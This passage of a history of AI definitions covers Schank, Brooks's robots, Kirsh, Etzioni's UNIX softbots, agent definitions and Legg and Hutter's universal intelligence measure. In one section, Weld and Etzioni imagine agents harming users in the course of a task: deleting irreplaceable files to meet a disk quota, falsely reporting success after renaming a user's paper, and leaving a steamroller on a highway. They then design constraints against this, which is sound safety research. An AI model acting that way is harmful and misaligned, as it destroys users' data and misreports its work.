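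The scaling criterion is useful because it separates what a program did on its examples from what people concluded from them. But it is a shaky way to decide what counts as AI, because it depends on a guess about whether a program will scale, and that guess can change with the price of computer memory. Schank recognized this problem by 1991, when he imagined a program that stored every English word and compared the sounds, and avoided saying whether it would be AI. He also accepted SHRDLU as AI because it contained AI ideas, although he never expected it to scale, which meant that failing to scale could no longer rule a program out.

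Schank's final position combined size and learning. A person with three stories to tell can easily choose one, but a person with thousands needs a well-organised memory, and Schank thought intelligence begins to matter at that point. "There is no intelligence without real, and changeable, knowledge," he wrote. In the abstract of the published article, he therefore describes an AI program as one that can change as a result of its interactions with the user and handles hundreds or thousands of examples instead of a handful.

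### The charge of rationalism

Other critics thought Schank's account had problems more basic than the question of size. Coyne places it in the rationalist tradition of Descartes and Leibniz. By separating internal knowledge from world knowledge, Schank assumes an inner self that knows things and an outer world that it knows about. He also assumes that people act by forming goals and carrying out plans, and that researchers can write down the knowledge involved as rules or similar structures. Coyne objects that Schank treats these assumptions as unproblematic.

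Most of the detailed objections Coyne reports come from Winograd, SHRDLU's author, who had become a critic by 1986, and his co-author Fernando Flores. They argued that knowledge can be called subjective or objective only within a particular situation. They also argued that no formal description captures everything we know in a situation, because people devise such descriptions at the time for some purpose. In their view, we often construct our intentions after the event, and we are so used to blueprints, procedures and talk of goals that we mistake planning for a basic function of the mind. Like the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, they drew on phenomenology, a branch of philosophy that starts from experience as people live it. Someone absorbed in a hobby or walking around the office doesn't seem to be consulting a plan. In Coyne's account, Schank replied that habit has made the goals and plans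 internal, so they operate without reflection.

That answer is hard to test, because it allows hidden plans wherever nobody can find open ones. Schank had moved some way towards the critics in 1980, when he replaced ready-made scripts with structures that the mind assembles to suit the occasion. But he still thought of those structures as stored representations, and the critics objected to representation itself. Their arguments are much weaker against the five features. A machine could talk with us, cope with new situations and improve with practice whether or not it contained an explicit list of its goals, and an observer could check those abilities from outside. Only internal knowledge comes close to requiring that a machine hold a description of itself. None of the five requires a body, and on that point Schank differed most from Rodney Brooks, who was building robots at MIT in the same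 years.

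## Brooks's autonomous robots, 1986 to 1991

A program could show all five of Schank's features through a keyboard and a screen, but Rodney Brooks thought this was the wrong place for researchers to start. He had worked on planning and symbolic models himself until the early 1980s. *Intelligence without Representation* (Jordanous, 2020) quotes his later explanation of why he stopped: an insect can fly and find its way with about a hundred thousand neurons, so it can't be doing the complex symbolic mathematics that he had been writing for machines.

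Brooks set out his programme in the paper from which Jordanous took her title. He wrote the paper in 1986 and 1987, but it wasn't published until 1991. He wanted to build completely autonomous mobile agents that share the world with people, and that those people see as intelligent beings. An autonomous agent senses its surroundings and acts in them over time without step-by-step human direction. Brooks called his agents *Creatures* and set four requirements for them. A Creature must respond appropriately, and in time, to changes around it. It must be robust, so that a small change in its surroundings makes it only slightly less capable. It must keep several goals and switch between them as circumstances allow, taking advantage of luck. It must also do something in the world, or have some purpose in being there. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks also wanted the robots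 to run for long periods in places that already existed for some other purpose, doing something useful for whoever wanted them there.

Brooks's aim depends partly on what people think of the machine, as Turing's test does. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test*, Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and held that whether a machine thinks depends as much on us as on the machine. But Turing's interrogator judges typed answers, while the people around a Creature judge it by how it moves around among them. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) called Turing's approach a "totally disembodied view of intelligence".

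An observer can check the four requirements without having an opinion about intelligence. They can step in front of the robot and time its reaction, or rearrange the furniture and see whether it still works. The requirements are a criterion, but Brooks declined to define intelligence because he feared that doing so would start a philosophical regress. He settled for an informal notion, "the sort of stuff that humans do, pretty much all the time".

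The criterion is easy to meet. A cockroach meets at least three of the requirements, because it reacts quickly, copes with disorder and switches between feeding and fleeing. That probably wouldn't have bothered Brooks, who thought many animals were intelligent to some degree. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks 1990) takes its title from his remark that it is unfair to deny elephants any intelligence worth studying just because they don't play chess.

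### The case for starting with moving and sensing

Brooks's best-known argument uses the timetable of evolution. He dates single cells to about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish to 550 million, mammals to 250 million, and people in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. He puts agriculture at 19,000 years old, writing at less than 5,000, and expert knowledge at a few hundred. He infers that language, reasoning and expertise are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around, sense its surroundings and stay alive, because those abilities took so much longer to evolve.

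The dates support Brooks's argument less than they seem to. About 84 per cent of the 3.5 billion years had passed before the first fish, and in that time evolution was producing cells and plants rather than perfecting the vision and movement that a robot needs. Fish and their descendants have still had more than 200 times as long as people. The bigger problem is that time is a poor measure of difficulty, because evolution has no target and a useful ability may not appear for ages if nothing selects for it.

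Brooks considered a rival reading of the evolutionary timetable, in which symbols were the key invention and AI researchers can start with them, skipping the long preparation. He replied that mobile robots based on symbols performed worse than robots grounded in the physical world. That is evidence only about mobile robots around 1990, not about evolution. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh suggested another reading in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991). He pointed out that people with language can teach one another what they have learned, which is much faster than genetic change. Higher skills could therefore have appeared quickly without being simple. So the timetable gives some support to a choice about what to build first, but it doesn't show that intelligence consists of moving and sensing.

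Brooks also accused researchers of doing the hard part of the work themselves. In a standard planning problem, a hungry person sits in a room with a chair and some bananas hanging out of reach. A young child could suggest what to do from a photograph of the scene. An AI program instead received a few statements from its programmers, such as that a person can sit or stand on a chair. Real chairs vary in size, strength, shape and covering, but the programmers had already decided that none of this mattered, which left the program little to do except search. The right description also depends on the task. Brooks notes that a list of boxes, bananas and which objects are above others is enough for reaching the fruit, but not for deciding whether it is rotten.

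Brooks used the medical program MYCIN as another example. If a user told it that a patient had a ruptured aorta and was losing a pint of blood a minute, it would look for a bacterial cause. McCarthy had complained that MYCIN lacked common sense, and Brooks extended that complaint to nearly the whole field.

The argument is a strong criticism of what such programs showed, because we can't credit a program with work that its programmers did. But Brooks went further and held that this kind of abstraction is the essence of intelligence, and that definition causes trouble for his own robots. As Kirsh explains, the designer of such a robot has to find features that reliably indicate what matters for a task. A door, for instance, might show up as a top right corner and a bottom left corner, suitably arranged. A designer who tunes a robot to those corners has also done the abstracting, and put the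 result into the wiring instead of a list of statements.

Brooks's third argument was against internal models of the world. Shakey, a robot built at the Stanford Research Institute in the late 1960s, and the Cart, built at Stanford University, sensed their surroundings, built a model from the readings, planned a path through the model and then moved. Brooks recalls that they were excruciatingly slow, even though they used some of the most powerful computers available and worked in specially prepared rooms. The Cart took so long that shadows shifted with the sun and confused its estimate of its position. Brooks argued instead that "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot can look again rather than consult a stored description.

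Looking again also avoids some problems with bad sensors. In *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures*, Brooks describes a robot whose compass gave a different north in different parts of the building, but a consistent one at any given place. A robot that combines all its readings into one map has to reconcile these errors, but one that follows a wall may only need to keep three sonar readings within certain limits, without working out exactly where the wall is. Even Shakey, the standard example of a planning robot, carried out its basic actions this way. Its planner issued simple commands, and tight loops between sensing and movement handled details such as how a block would slide when pushed.

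Building robots without an internal model of the world is good engineering advice when their sensors can detect everything that matters. It helps much less when a robot has to account for what is behind a closed door or what will happen tomorrow. The advice is also about method, so a robot's success without a model doesn't show that a robot with a good model would be less intelligent.

### The physical grounding hypothesis

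Brooks called his general claim about intelligent systems the *physical grounding hypothesis*. It holds that to build an intelligent system "it is necessary to have its representations grounded in the physical world". The system must get all its knowledge from physical sensors, not typed input, and express all its goals as physical action, not typed output. Brooks offered this as a replacement for Newell and Simon's symbol system hypothesis, which he considered fundamentally flawed. Like them, he called his hypothesis empirical.

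An intelligent system that had only ever exchanged typed text would disprove Brooks's hypothesis, just as a single exception would disprove Newell and Simon's claim of necessity. Successful robots can't prove the hypothesis, since each shows only that grounding is enough for what that robot does. Brooks was more careful in 1991. He described patients with brain damage who can't carry out simple deliberate tasks with their fingers but can still thread a needle or play the piano well. He took such cases as signs that people don't run on one central store of knowledge with one central controller, so intelligence doesn't require the traditional design. But he added that nobody knew whether it required the human design either, and that neither side could assume its approach was necessary, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis he had published in 1990.

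### The subsumption architecture

Brooks put his method into practice with the *subsumption architecture*, a way of organising a robot's control program. Earlier designers had divided the program by function, with separate parts for perception, modelling, planning and movement, so the robot did nothing until many of them worked together. Brooks divided it by behaviour into layers, each of which generally runs from sensors to motors and makes the robot do something. The programmer gets the lowest layer working, leaves it alone and adds the next one on top.

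The layers consist of small units called augmented finite state machines. A finite state machine is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them according to fixed rules. Brooks added registers, which hold numbers, and timers. When a message arrives or a timer runs out, a unit may change state and send a small number along a wire to another unit. The number has no meaning in itself, and its effect depends entirely on how the designer built the sender and the receiver.

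Layers often send conflicting commands about where the robot should go, and a designer can let a higher layer override a lower one by connecting it to the lower layer's wires. In *inhibition*, a message from the higher layer briefly blocks the messages on a wire. In *suppression*, it also replaces them, and the receiving unit handles the replacement as if it came from the usual source. On most of the MIT robots each block lasted about 0.08 seconds, so the lower layer regained control almost immediately once the higher layer stopped sending messages.

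Allen, the group's first robot, had three layers. As Brooks describes it, the lowest kept Allen from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, which weakened with the square of the distance, and added these forces together. If the total force was large enough, Allen moved in the direction of that force. A separate reflex halted the robot if something was right in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen would sit in the middle of a room until someone approached, then scurry away.

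The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it picked a random heading, added the forces from nearby obstacles and used the result to suppress the first layer's choice of direction. The halting reflex kept working as before. The third layer detected distant places and steered Allen towards them. Its heading suppressed the random one, but avoiding obstacles could still take Allen off course, so the third layer measured how far Allen had actually travelled and sent corrections.

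Tom and Jerry, two identical toy cars, each had four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was closer than a set distance. Each car's whole program fitted on one chip with only 256 logic gates. The two lower layers made the car avoid obstacles and wander, much as Allen's did, and the third steered it towards anything that moved. Because the lowest layer stopped the car before it hit anything, the car followed moving objects at a short distance, although no part of the program specified this behaviour.

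### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert is a better example of a robot without goals than Allen, because Brooks says that Allen's top layer selected a goal to head towards. Jonathan Connell, a member of Brooks's group, programmed Herbert to wander around offices, take empty soda cans from people's desks and bring them back to where it had started. Its behaviours did not send messages to one another, and the program kept no information for longer than three seconds.

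When Herbert's laser scanner found something shaped like a can, it drove the robot until the arm was lined up with the object. The behaviours that controlled the arm monitored the wheels and began moving the arm when the wheels stopped turning, without any message from the scanner. Sensors on the arm guided the hand until it had a finger on either side of the can. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the arm retracted. Herbert navigated by rules such as turning left after passing southbound through a door. It followed one set of rules when its hand was empty and another when the gap between its fingers showed that it was holding a can. Connell chose the two sets so that the second would bring Herbert back the way it had come.

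Herbert's program contained no goal of getting a can, no plan and no map, though anyone watching would say that the robot wanted a can, worked out how to get it and remembered the way home. Each step changed something in the world, such as the motion of the wheels or the gap between the fingers, and that change set off the next step. This let Herbert take advantage of luck. If someone put a can in its hand, the hand closed and the arm retracted as if Herbert had found the can itself. A robot following a stored plan would first have had to detect that its plan was out of date.

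Brooks had better evidence for Herbert's separate skills than for its ability to combine them. He reports tens of successful trials at finding cans, more than 100 pick-ups and many hours of reliable navigation, but only one final run in which Herbert did everything together. The main obstacle was that the robot's chips worked loose after an average of fifteen minutes or less, so it fell far short of the long-lived Creature that Brooks had in mind.

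Connell wanted Herbert to collect cans, and he built that goal into the robot's sensors, its rules and their order of priority. Stopped wheels, for example, were a good sign that a can was within reach only because of how he had designed the rest of the robot. Herbert could therefore pursue the goal without representing it, but it couldn't switch to another one. Getting it to collect books would have required redesigning much of the robot.

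### Situatedness, embodiment and the observer

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks drew more general ideas from this work. A *situated* robot deals with its actual surroundings instead of an abstract description of them. It can still keep track of things, but it identifies them by what they are doing to it. His example was Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, which referred to "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now" rather than to a particular bee such as Bee-27. If another bee took over the chase, Pengi did not need to correct anything. Because Pengi played a video game, it also shows that a program can be situated without a body.

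Brooks gave two reasons for *embodiment*, which means having a physical body that senses and acts. First, a researcher with a real robot can't assume perfect sensors, so success shows that the design can cope with the world, though he admitted that researchers might simplify the robot's surroundings without realising it. Second, he thought that only a physical connection to the world could give symbols meaning, because explaining them only by further symbols leads to an endless regress. He supported this mainly by citing people who hold that human concepts grow out of bodily experience, along with evidence that the brain is closely tied to the body. This may well be true of people, but it doesn't settle whether every possible mind needs a body.

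*Emergence* describes how a robot comes to have abilities that nobody programmed directly. Traditional programmers wrote modules for perceiving and planning, and hoped that sensible behaviour would result. Brooks and his students instead wrote modules for behaviours such as avoiding obstacles and standing up, hoping that something like perception and planning would emerge. Brooks compared emergence to the heuristics that chess programs use to cut down their search, which usually help but are not guaranteed to. He listed making more than about a dozen behaviours work together as an open problem.

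Brooks summarised emergence with the slogan "intelligence is in the eye of the observer". Taken literally, this would mean that an observer can't be mistaken about whether something is intelligent. Yet in the same paper he warned that people readily credited Herbert with planning paths and building maps when it did neither. The two statements are consistent if observers are good at judging behaviour but not at identifying what produces it.

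Squirt, a 50-gram robot from the same laboratory, is a good test of that distinction. It hid in dark corners. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it moved towards the source of the noise and looked for a new place to hide. Its control program took up 1,300 bytes. A visitor could correctly say that Squirt behaved like a wary animal, but calling it frightened would be a guess about the mechanism. McCarthy's warning about easily led observers applies here at least as much as to typed conversation.

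Brooks believed that his approach could extend beyond insect-level intelligence to human intelligence, and that thought and consciousness would emerge, without being programmed, as robots dealt with a more complex world. He denied that he was exaggerating for effect or privately expected to add a conventional reasoning system on top, as some people suspected. He rightly called the question empirical, but no robot he had built by 1991 came close to testing his belief.

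### Kirsh on what concepts add

Kirsh wrote the most detailed early reply, which appeared in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as Brooks's paper. He agreed that creatures can do a startling amount without reasoning, but he objected to the idea that nearly all human activity, which he put at 97 per cent, can be explained this way.

Kirsh thought the argument was really about concepts, because Brooks's robots already had representations in a loose sense. Their wires carried signals that varied with things in the world. To have a concept, a creature must recognise what different things have in common and be able to combine that idea with others. Someone with the concept *red* can consider that an apple or the paint might be red, even when nothing red is in sight. Kirsh didn't require the creature to store anything like words in its head.

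Kirsh used jigsaw puzzles to show how far a creature can get without concepts. A player can usually tell from the shapes of a gap and a piece whether they fit. Good moves never spoil later good moves, so the player doesn't need to plan ahead. The hard part is knowing where to look. Kirsh called this kind of activity *situation-determined*, and he thought it could succeed only if enough cues were in view and no available move led to disaster later.

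Kirsh listed five kinds of activity that the immediate situation can't determine. Some involve predicting what other agents will do. Some respond to things beyond the range of the senses, such as precautions against a future danger. Others require an objective view of a situation, as when someone follows a new recipe or takes advice. The last two are problem-solving, such as working out how much paper will wrap a parcel, and creative activity, such as conversation or music. Pouring and stirring tea for guests may need only good reflexes, but the host also has to know how many people are coming and stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour.

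Kirsh also argued that concepts make learning and choice easier. A robot that recognises Coke cans by a red streak and a shiny circle has learned nothing it can use to recognise a coffee cup, although the two tasks look almost the same to us. To transfer the skill, it needs a more abstract description that fits both objects. To illustrate choice, Kirsh imagined a robot that opens the refrigerator and chooses from what is there according to its strongest want. This works for hunger and thirst, but not for someone who turns down an unappetising breakfast in exchange for a voucher for a five-course lunch, because the better option isn't in the refrigerator and choosing it means weighing taste, comfort, diet and time.

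Kirsh's case is strongest when a task depends on facts that no sensor can detect. The philosopher Andy Clark made a similar point in 1999, in a passage that Jordanous's history quotes. He expected more evidence of inner models as tasks become "more representation-hungry", meaning more concerned with things that are distant, abstract or don't exist. Kirsh is less convincing on how common such tasks are. He admitted that people had only intuitions about Brooks's claim that recall is too slow for most action, and that settling it would require measuring how long recall takes. He also acknowledged that the answer to the 97 per cent question depends on how one counts abilities. If recognising each new household object is a separate ability, people have a great many abilities that depend on concepts.

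### Which representations Brooks rejected

Kirsh finished revising his reply in January 1988. By 1991 Brooks could point to Toto, a robot that could find its way to places it couldn't currently sense. Maja Mataric programmed it to wander through offices, using twelve sonars and a compass to detect landmarks such as walls and corridors. Each time it found a new one, an unused piece of the control network came to represent that landmark and linked itself to the pieces for neighbouring landmarks. The linked pieces formed a map and also worked out the route. When someone pressed a button to choose a destination, a signal spread from the piece for that destination through the links to the piece for Toto's present position, where it provided a recommended direction.

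Brooks used Toto to answer the charge, which he called invalid, that he wanted robots with no representation at all. He said that he had rejected traditional representations and explicit representations of goals, but accepted partial models of the world suited to a particular task. He objected to a central store of symbols that stand one-for-one for objects and that a reasoning program can manipulate. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, a summary of the same work, he wrote that his approach had demonstrated representations, expectations, plans, goals and learning without using them in the traditional ways. The misunderstanding was partly his own fault because, as Jordanous points out, the original paper never directly defined "representation".

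The clarification greatly narrows the gap between Brooks and his opponents. The piece of Toto's network for a corridor seems to designate that corridor in Newell and Simon's sense, because Toto uses it to get there. When someone presses the button, the active piece seems to be an explicit representation of a goal, though not a central one. But Toto couldn't take such pieces apart and recombine them. It could head for a landmark, and even for the nearer of two, but it couldn't represent "go to the corridor unless someone is already there". Newell and Simon required that kind of combination of a symbol system, and Kirsh required it of a creature with concepts. So the real disagreement was about whether intelligence needs representations that can be combined freely, and Toto didn't settle it.

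### Schank's features beside Brooks's requirements

Schank and Brooks would have disagreed about Toto because they disagreed about representation. Schank and Owens put representation first among their ten problems for AI, writing that knowledge "must be represented in the machine in some manipulable form", and made it a benchmark of progress. They thought many programs were brittle because their representations were too sparse, whereas Brooks blamed researchers' habit of supplying representations at all.

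Brooks's four requirements have little in common with Schank's list. They omit communication and self-knowledge. A Creature has to live among people, but it doesn't have to talk to them or know what it doesn't know. The requirements also omit learning, which mattered most to Schank. Brooks's group did work on learning, and one early six-legged robot learned to coordinate its legs in a minute or two, after about twenty trials per leg, which meets Schank's demand in a small way. But by 1991 none of the robots had learned an entirely new behaviour, and a Creature that never learned anything could still satisfy all four requirements. Creativity is missing too, except in the limited sense of finding another way round an obstacle.

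Schank's list does not include speed, robustness or a physical place in the world. A program could take a day to answer each question and still have all five features, but a Creature that took a day to step aside would have failed. Schank and Owens knew that perception was hard. They pointed out that our eyes detect patterns of light and shadow, not doorways, cliffs or oncoming cars, and their second problem was how we get from one to the other. But they explained it largely through sentences about John taking buses and aspirins, in which someone has already turned the light and shadow into words.

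Both lists include goals, and the difference between Schank and Brooks matters most there. Schank placed wants and plans inside the entity, so in a program they would be structures that a programmer could point to. For Brooks, a goal may be only a pattern in what the robot does. He wrote that an observer "might say that a creature is doing some particular task", and treated tasks such as following a wall or cleaning a floor as descriptions of behaviour from outside.

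In familiar circumstances, the two accounts can lead to the same judgment of a machine. Herbert does fairly well on Schank and Owens's test of changing the situation, since it coped with cluttered desks, moving people and cans that arrived unexpectedly. It does badly when the new situation requires an action that nobody built in, or giving up one goal to serve another. A machine that represents its goals and plans at least has something to revise in such a case, although Schank's programs show that having a plan doesn't guarantee revising it well.

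An engineer can look for a planning program's goals in its data, but to discover Herbert's goals, the engineer would have to watch the robot in many different rooms or ask Connell, who built it.

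## Software agents, rational agents and a formal measure, 1993 to 2007

Herbert could only collect soda cans, because Connell had built that goal into its sensors and rules. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, wanted agents that would accept new goals. In *Intelligence without Robots*, Etzioni (1993) replied to Brooks that even researchers who want to study complete agents in the real world can do without robots, because an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Experiments there require much less money, effort and expertise.

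Etzioni called his agents *softbots*, short for software robots. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes one named Rodney, which worked in UNIX, an operating system that people control by typing commands. Rodney used commands that report something, such as the one that lists the files in a directory, as its sensors, and commands that change something, such as the one that renames a file, in place of arms and wheels. A user could tell it to display any new post on a bulletin board that contained the word "bicycle", or to compress at midnight every file over ten megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week. Rodney worked out which commands would achieve the goal, and often had to run some of them to learn enough to finish its plan. Etzioni, Lesh and Segal wrote that a softbot had explicit goals, whereas a "Brooksian Creature" merely followed instincts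 programmed in advance.

Rodney could not hold a complete model of UNIX, which was far too large and changed as people logged in and renamed or deleted files. It therefore marked statements as true, false or unknown, and it treated finding something out as a different goal from making it true. Without that distinction, a softbot asked to find the file called "core-dump" might rename somebody's paper "core-dump" and report success, and the paper would be lost if the user then deleted core-dump.

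Brooks could object that the files in UNIX come with names, so a softbot never has to identify objects from light and shadow. Etzioni counted this as an advantage, because he thought the mechanics of perception and movement were distracting researchers from the core problems of AI. His view leaves open whether perception is one of those core problems. But Brooks's complaint that researchers do the hard part themselves is weaker here, because the designers of UNIX chose its files and directories for human users, not to make a softbot's task easier. An operating system can also test most of what Brooks asked of a Creature, including timely reactions and the ability to manage several goals.

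Etzioni was arguing about where to do research, and Rodney didn't show that a program could become generally intelligent without a body. Etzioni and colleagues listed eight capabilities a softbot should have, including learning, understanding natural language and cooperating with others, and admitted that theirs had only a small but growing subset. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes its successor, which had a much larger environment. It used the search services of the early internet as sensors and acted through mail and file transfer, among other means.

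### Keeping a software agent from doing harm

Etzioni and his colleague Daniel Weld soon considered the damage that a program able to delete files could do. Their paper, *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni 1994), takes its title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They imagined a softbot that is told to bring disk use below 90 per cent and does so by deleting irreplaceable files without copying them to tape. They also imagined a construction robot that fills a pothole as ordered and leaves the steamroller in the middle of a busy highway. Each machine carried out its order, so neither showed a lack of intelligence if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals.

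Weld and Etzioni proposed giving the agent a list of constraints along with its goal. The stricter kind, *dont-disturb*, forbids any action that would make a given condition false. For the softbot, the condition could be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The softbot can then delete a file only after backing it up. The constraint protects only what was true when the agent received its order. If a user wants a set of files kept private and one of them is already public, the softbot mustn't expose any more of them, but it doesn't have to make that one private. Such constraints can never conflict, since a plan with no actions satisfies them all.

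The agent checks each action before adding it to its plan. Suppose it is thinking of deleting a file called paper.tex. It first calculates when the deletion would break the constraint, which is whenever paper.tex has no copy on tape. It can then do one of four things:

- *Disavow* the harm, if the damaging effect was already true at the start and the action makes nothing worse.
- *Confront* it, if the action does damage only under some condition, by making sure that the condition is false at the time.
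- *Evade* it, by arranging for the constraint to hold in some other way.
- *Refuse* the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Disavowal fails for paper.tex because the file exists, and confrontation fails because deleting a file always removes it. So the softbot must either copy the file to tape first or leave it alone. If it can't free enough space safely, it has to disobey the user.

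A milder constraint, *restore*, applies only at the end of the plan. For example, a softbot that decompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards. The user's order takes priority over *restore*, so the softbot can leave a mess if that is the only way to do the job. It plans the job first and the tidying second, which is quick, but it may choose an action that makes a permanent mess when a cleaner one would have worked equally well.

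Weld and Etzioni considered giving the agent a complete ranking of possible outcomes instead. The agent could then weigh a small harm against a large benefit, but it might have to examine every possible plan to find the best one. They also considered purely reactive agents in Brooks's style. Someone would have to design the safety of such an agent again for every goal and every user's idea of harm, which is a good argument for goals and constraints that people can read and edit.

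Weld and Etzioni's guarantee holds only if the agent knows everything relevant about its world, nothing else changes that world, and every action has predictable effects. Etzioni and colleagues had recommended UNIX partly because it violates the first two conditions. Weld and Etzioni acknowledged the gap and called it the most important open question. The method also protects only what someone thought to list. A rule against deleting files won't stop a softbot from mailing them to a stranger. Weld and Etzioni feared that an agent told not to allow harm through inaction might neglect useful work and spend all its time looking for danger.

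### Thermostats and payroll programs

By the mid-1990s, people were calling many kinds of software "agents". Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions and found no agreement. The broadest came from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), which defines an agent as anything we can think of as sensing its surroundings and acting on them. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that this makes every program an agent if input counts as sensing and output as acting.

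They define an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and part of it, and that senses and acts on that environment over time "in pursuit of its own agenda". Its actions must also affect what it senses later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because the cheques it prints don't normally change its next input, and because it runs once and then waits to be called again. An ordinary spell checker fails for the same reasons, though one that corrects mistakes as a person types might qualify. Whether a system is an agent can also depend on its environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in the dark.

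A thermostat meets every condition in Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it will sense next. They accepted this, remarking that strange things happen at the extremes of a definition. They counted goals built in by a designer as the agent's own. Requiring an agent to choose its own agenda would have excluded thermostats, but it would also have excluded softbots.

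Franklin and Graesser meant their definition of agency to cover a very broad class, which people could narrow by adding further properties. Communication and learning, both central for Schank, were optional. The definition's inclusion of thermostats is a problem only for someone who expects it to identify intelligence too. Russell and Norvig were even less strict. They regarded the idea of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", so a thermostat is an agent whenever it helps to think of it as one.

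### Thinking or acting, like people or ideally

We also need a standard for judging an agent. As Sweeney (2003) recounts in *That's AI?*, Russell and Norvig sorted the definitions of AI in eight textbooks by whether they concern thinking or behaviour, and by whether they measure the machine against people or against an ideal. Two textbooks fell into each of the four resulting groups. The examples below are mostly Sweeney's.

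| | Like people | Ideally |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | The General Problem Solver, which followed the steps people take | CYC, which draws logical conclusions from a huge store of hand-written facts |
| Acting | Turing's imitation game; ELIZA, an early conversation program | Deep Blue, which looked for the best chess move by any means |

Russell and Norvig's textbook is about systems that act rationally. A *rational agent* does whatever it can expect to work best for its goals, given what it knows. An agent can be rational even when its action fails, because the best choice available may not work.

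This standard has practical advantages over the other three. A researcher who wants a machine to think like a person must first know how people think, which psychologists are still working out. One who wants it to act like a person must reproduce human failings, such as the wrong sum in Turing's sample dialogue. Ideal thinking avoids both difficulties, but perfect reasoning is useless if it finishes too late, and some good actions need no reasoning. When people approached the robot Allen, for example, it moved away without drawing any conclusions. Rational action can include both reasoning and reflexes, and researchers can judge both by their results. They can also use probability and decision theory to determine which action is best and how far a program falls short.

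Customers usually want the best answer too. Sweeney's example is a gravely ill patient, who could be harmed by a machine that copies a doctor's mistakes. The textbook's success also helped. By 1999, 561 courses at 463 schools had adopted it, according to its authors.

Sweeney went through the textbook's 1,374 references to scientific work to see which kind of AI the field's researchers worked on. She set aside 378 that she couldn't find or that belonged to fields such as psychology and logic, and classified the other 996 by the machine each one described. She counted 987 as aiming at ideal behaviour and 27 as aiming at human behaviour, 22 of which also modelled human thinking. Another nine, all on robots of the kind Brooks built, didn't fit any of Russell and Norvig's groups well, so she added a class for animal behaviour.

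The classes overlap, so the numbers add up to more than 996. Sweeney counted all the human-like works except ELIZA, 26 of 27, as ideal too. The ideal class included any work that tried to get the right answer at a task people do. Most engineering would qualify, so the 99 per cent is less surprising than it looks. Sweeney acknowledged that she had chosen the classes in advance and that Russell and Norvig had chosen the references. When she repeated the count with another textbook, some of the classes changed by 10 to 20 per cent but the overall result held. Her added class is harder to defend, because it depends on how a robot works inside, and a robot that reliably fetches cans could equally count as acting ideally.

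The count is good evidence that most researchers were not trying to copy people. The public seems to have expected them to. Nine of the ten computing and general reference works that Sweeney consulted defined AI by comparison with human beings.

### Universal intelligence, term by term

The rational agent gives us a standard for each task but no way to compare agents that are good at different tasks. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply one in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began with ten definitions of human intelligence, most of them by psychologists, and found that these generally describe someone who deals with an environment, succeeds at some goal and copes with situations nobody could have fully foreseen. They concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

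McCarthy's definition also mentioned goals, but Legg and Hutter added the ability to achieve them in a wide range of environments, which Deep Blue lacks. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it. Legg and Hutter didn't list features as Schank did, because they thought of reasoning, planning and learning as causes of intelligence, and a machine might achieve the same success through abilities that people don't have.

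To turn the sentence into a formula, they let the agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a *reward*, a number that measures how well the agent is doing. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, then sees the coins and gets a dollar if it was right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice and change its guess.

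The agent, π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards. The environment, μ, is a similar rule for observations and rewards. Neither rule specifies its inner workings, so π could be a program, a giant table of answers or a person pressing buttons. Reward represents the goal because it requires so little of the agent, just as we can give a dog a treat even though we can't explain a goal to it in words.

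V, the agent's score in one environment, is the total reward it can expect there. Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another averages 0.2 for 80 rounds of exploring and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first has 90 points and the explorer 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a cut-off, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The way each environment gives out reward then determines how much early success matters.

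E is the set of all environments of this kind that a computer could simulate, including those with random events whose probabilities a program can calculate. Legg and Hutter left out environments that no program can describe, since nobody could test an agent in one.

E contains infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simpler ones more weight. They measured the complexity K of an environment by the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment of complexity K has weight 2^(−K).

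This weighting is based on Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 will expect 10, and intelligence tests mark that answer as correct, although Legg and Hutter give a formula with fourth powers that fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. In another of their examples, a stranger offers you twenty ten-dollar notes one at a time and hands over each note if you say yes. After twelve rounds, saying yes again is the intelligent choice, even if the stranger secretly plans to shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth and a less intelligent person who says no would survive by luck. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward choices that are sensible given what the agent knows, and they thought favouring simple environments would do so on average.

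The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum of its scores:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

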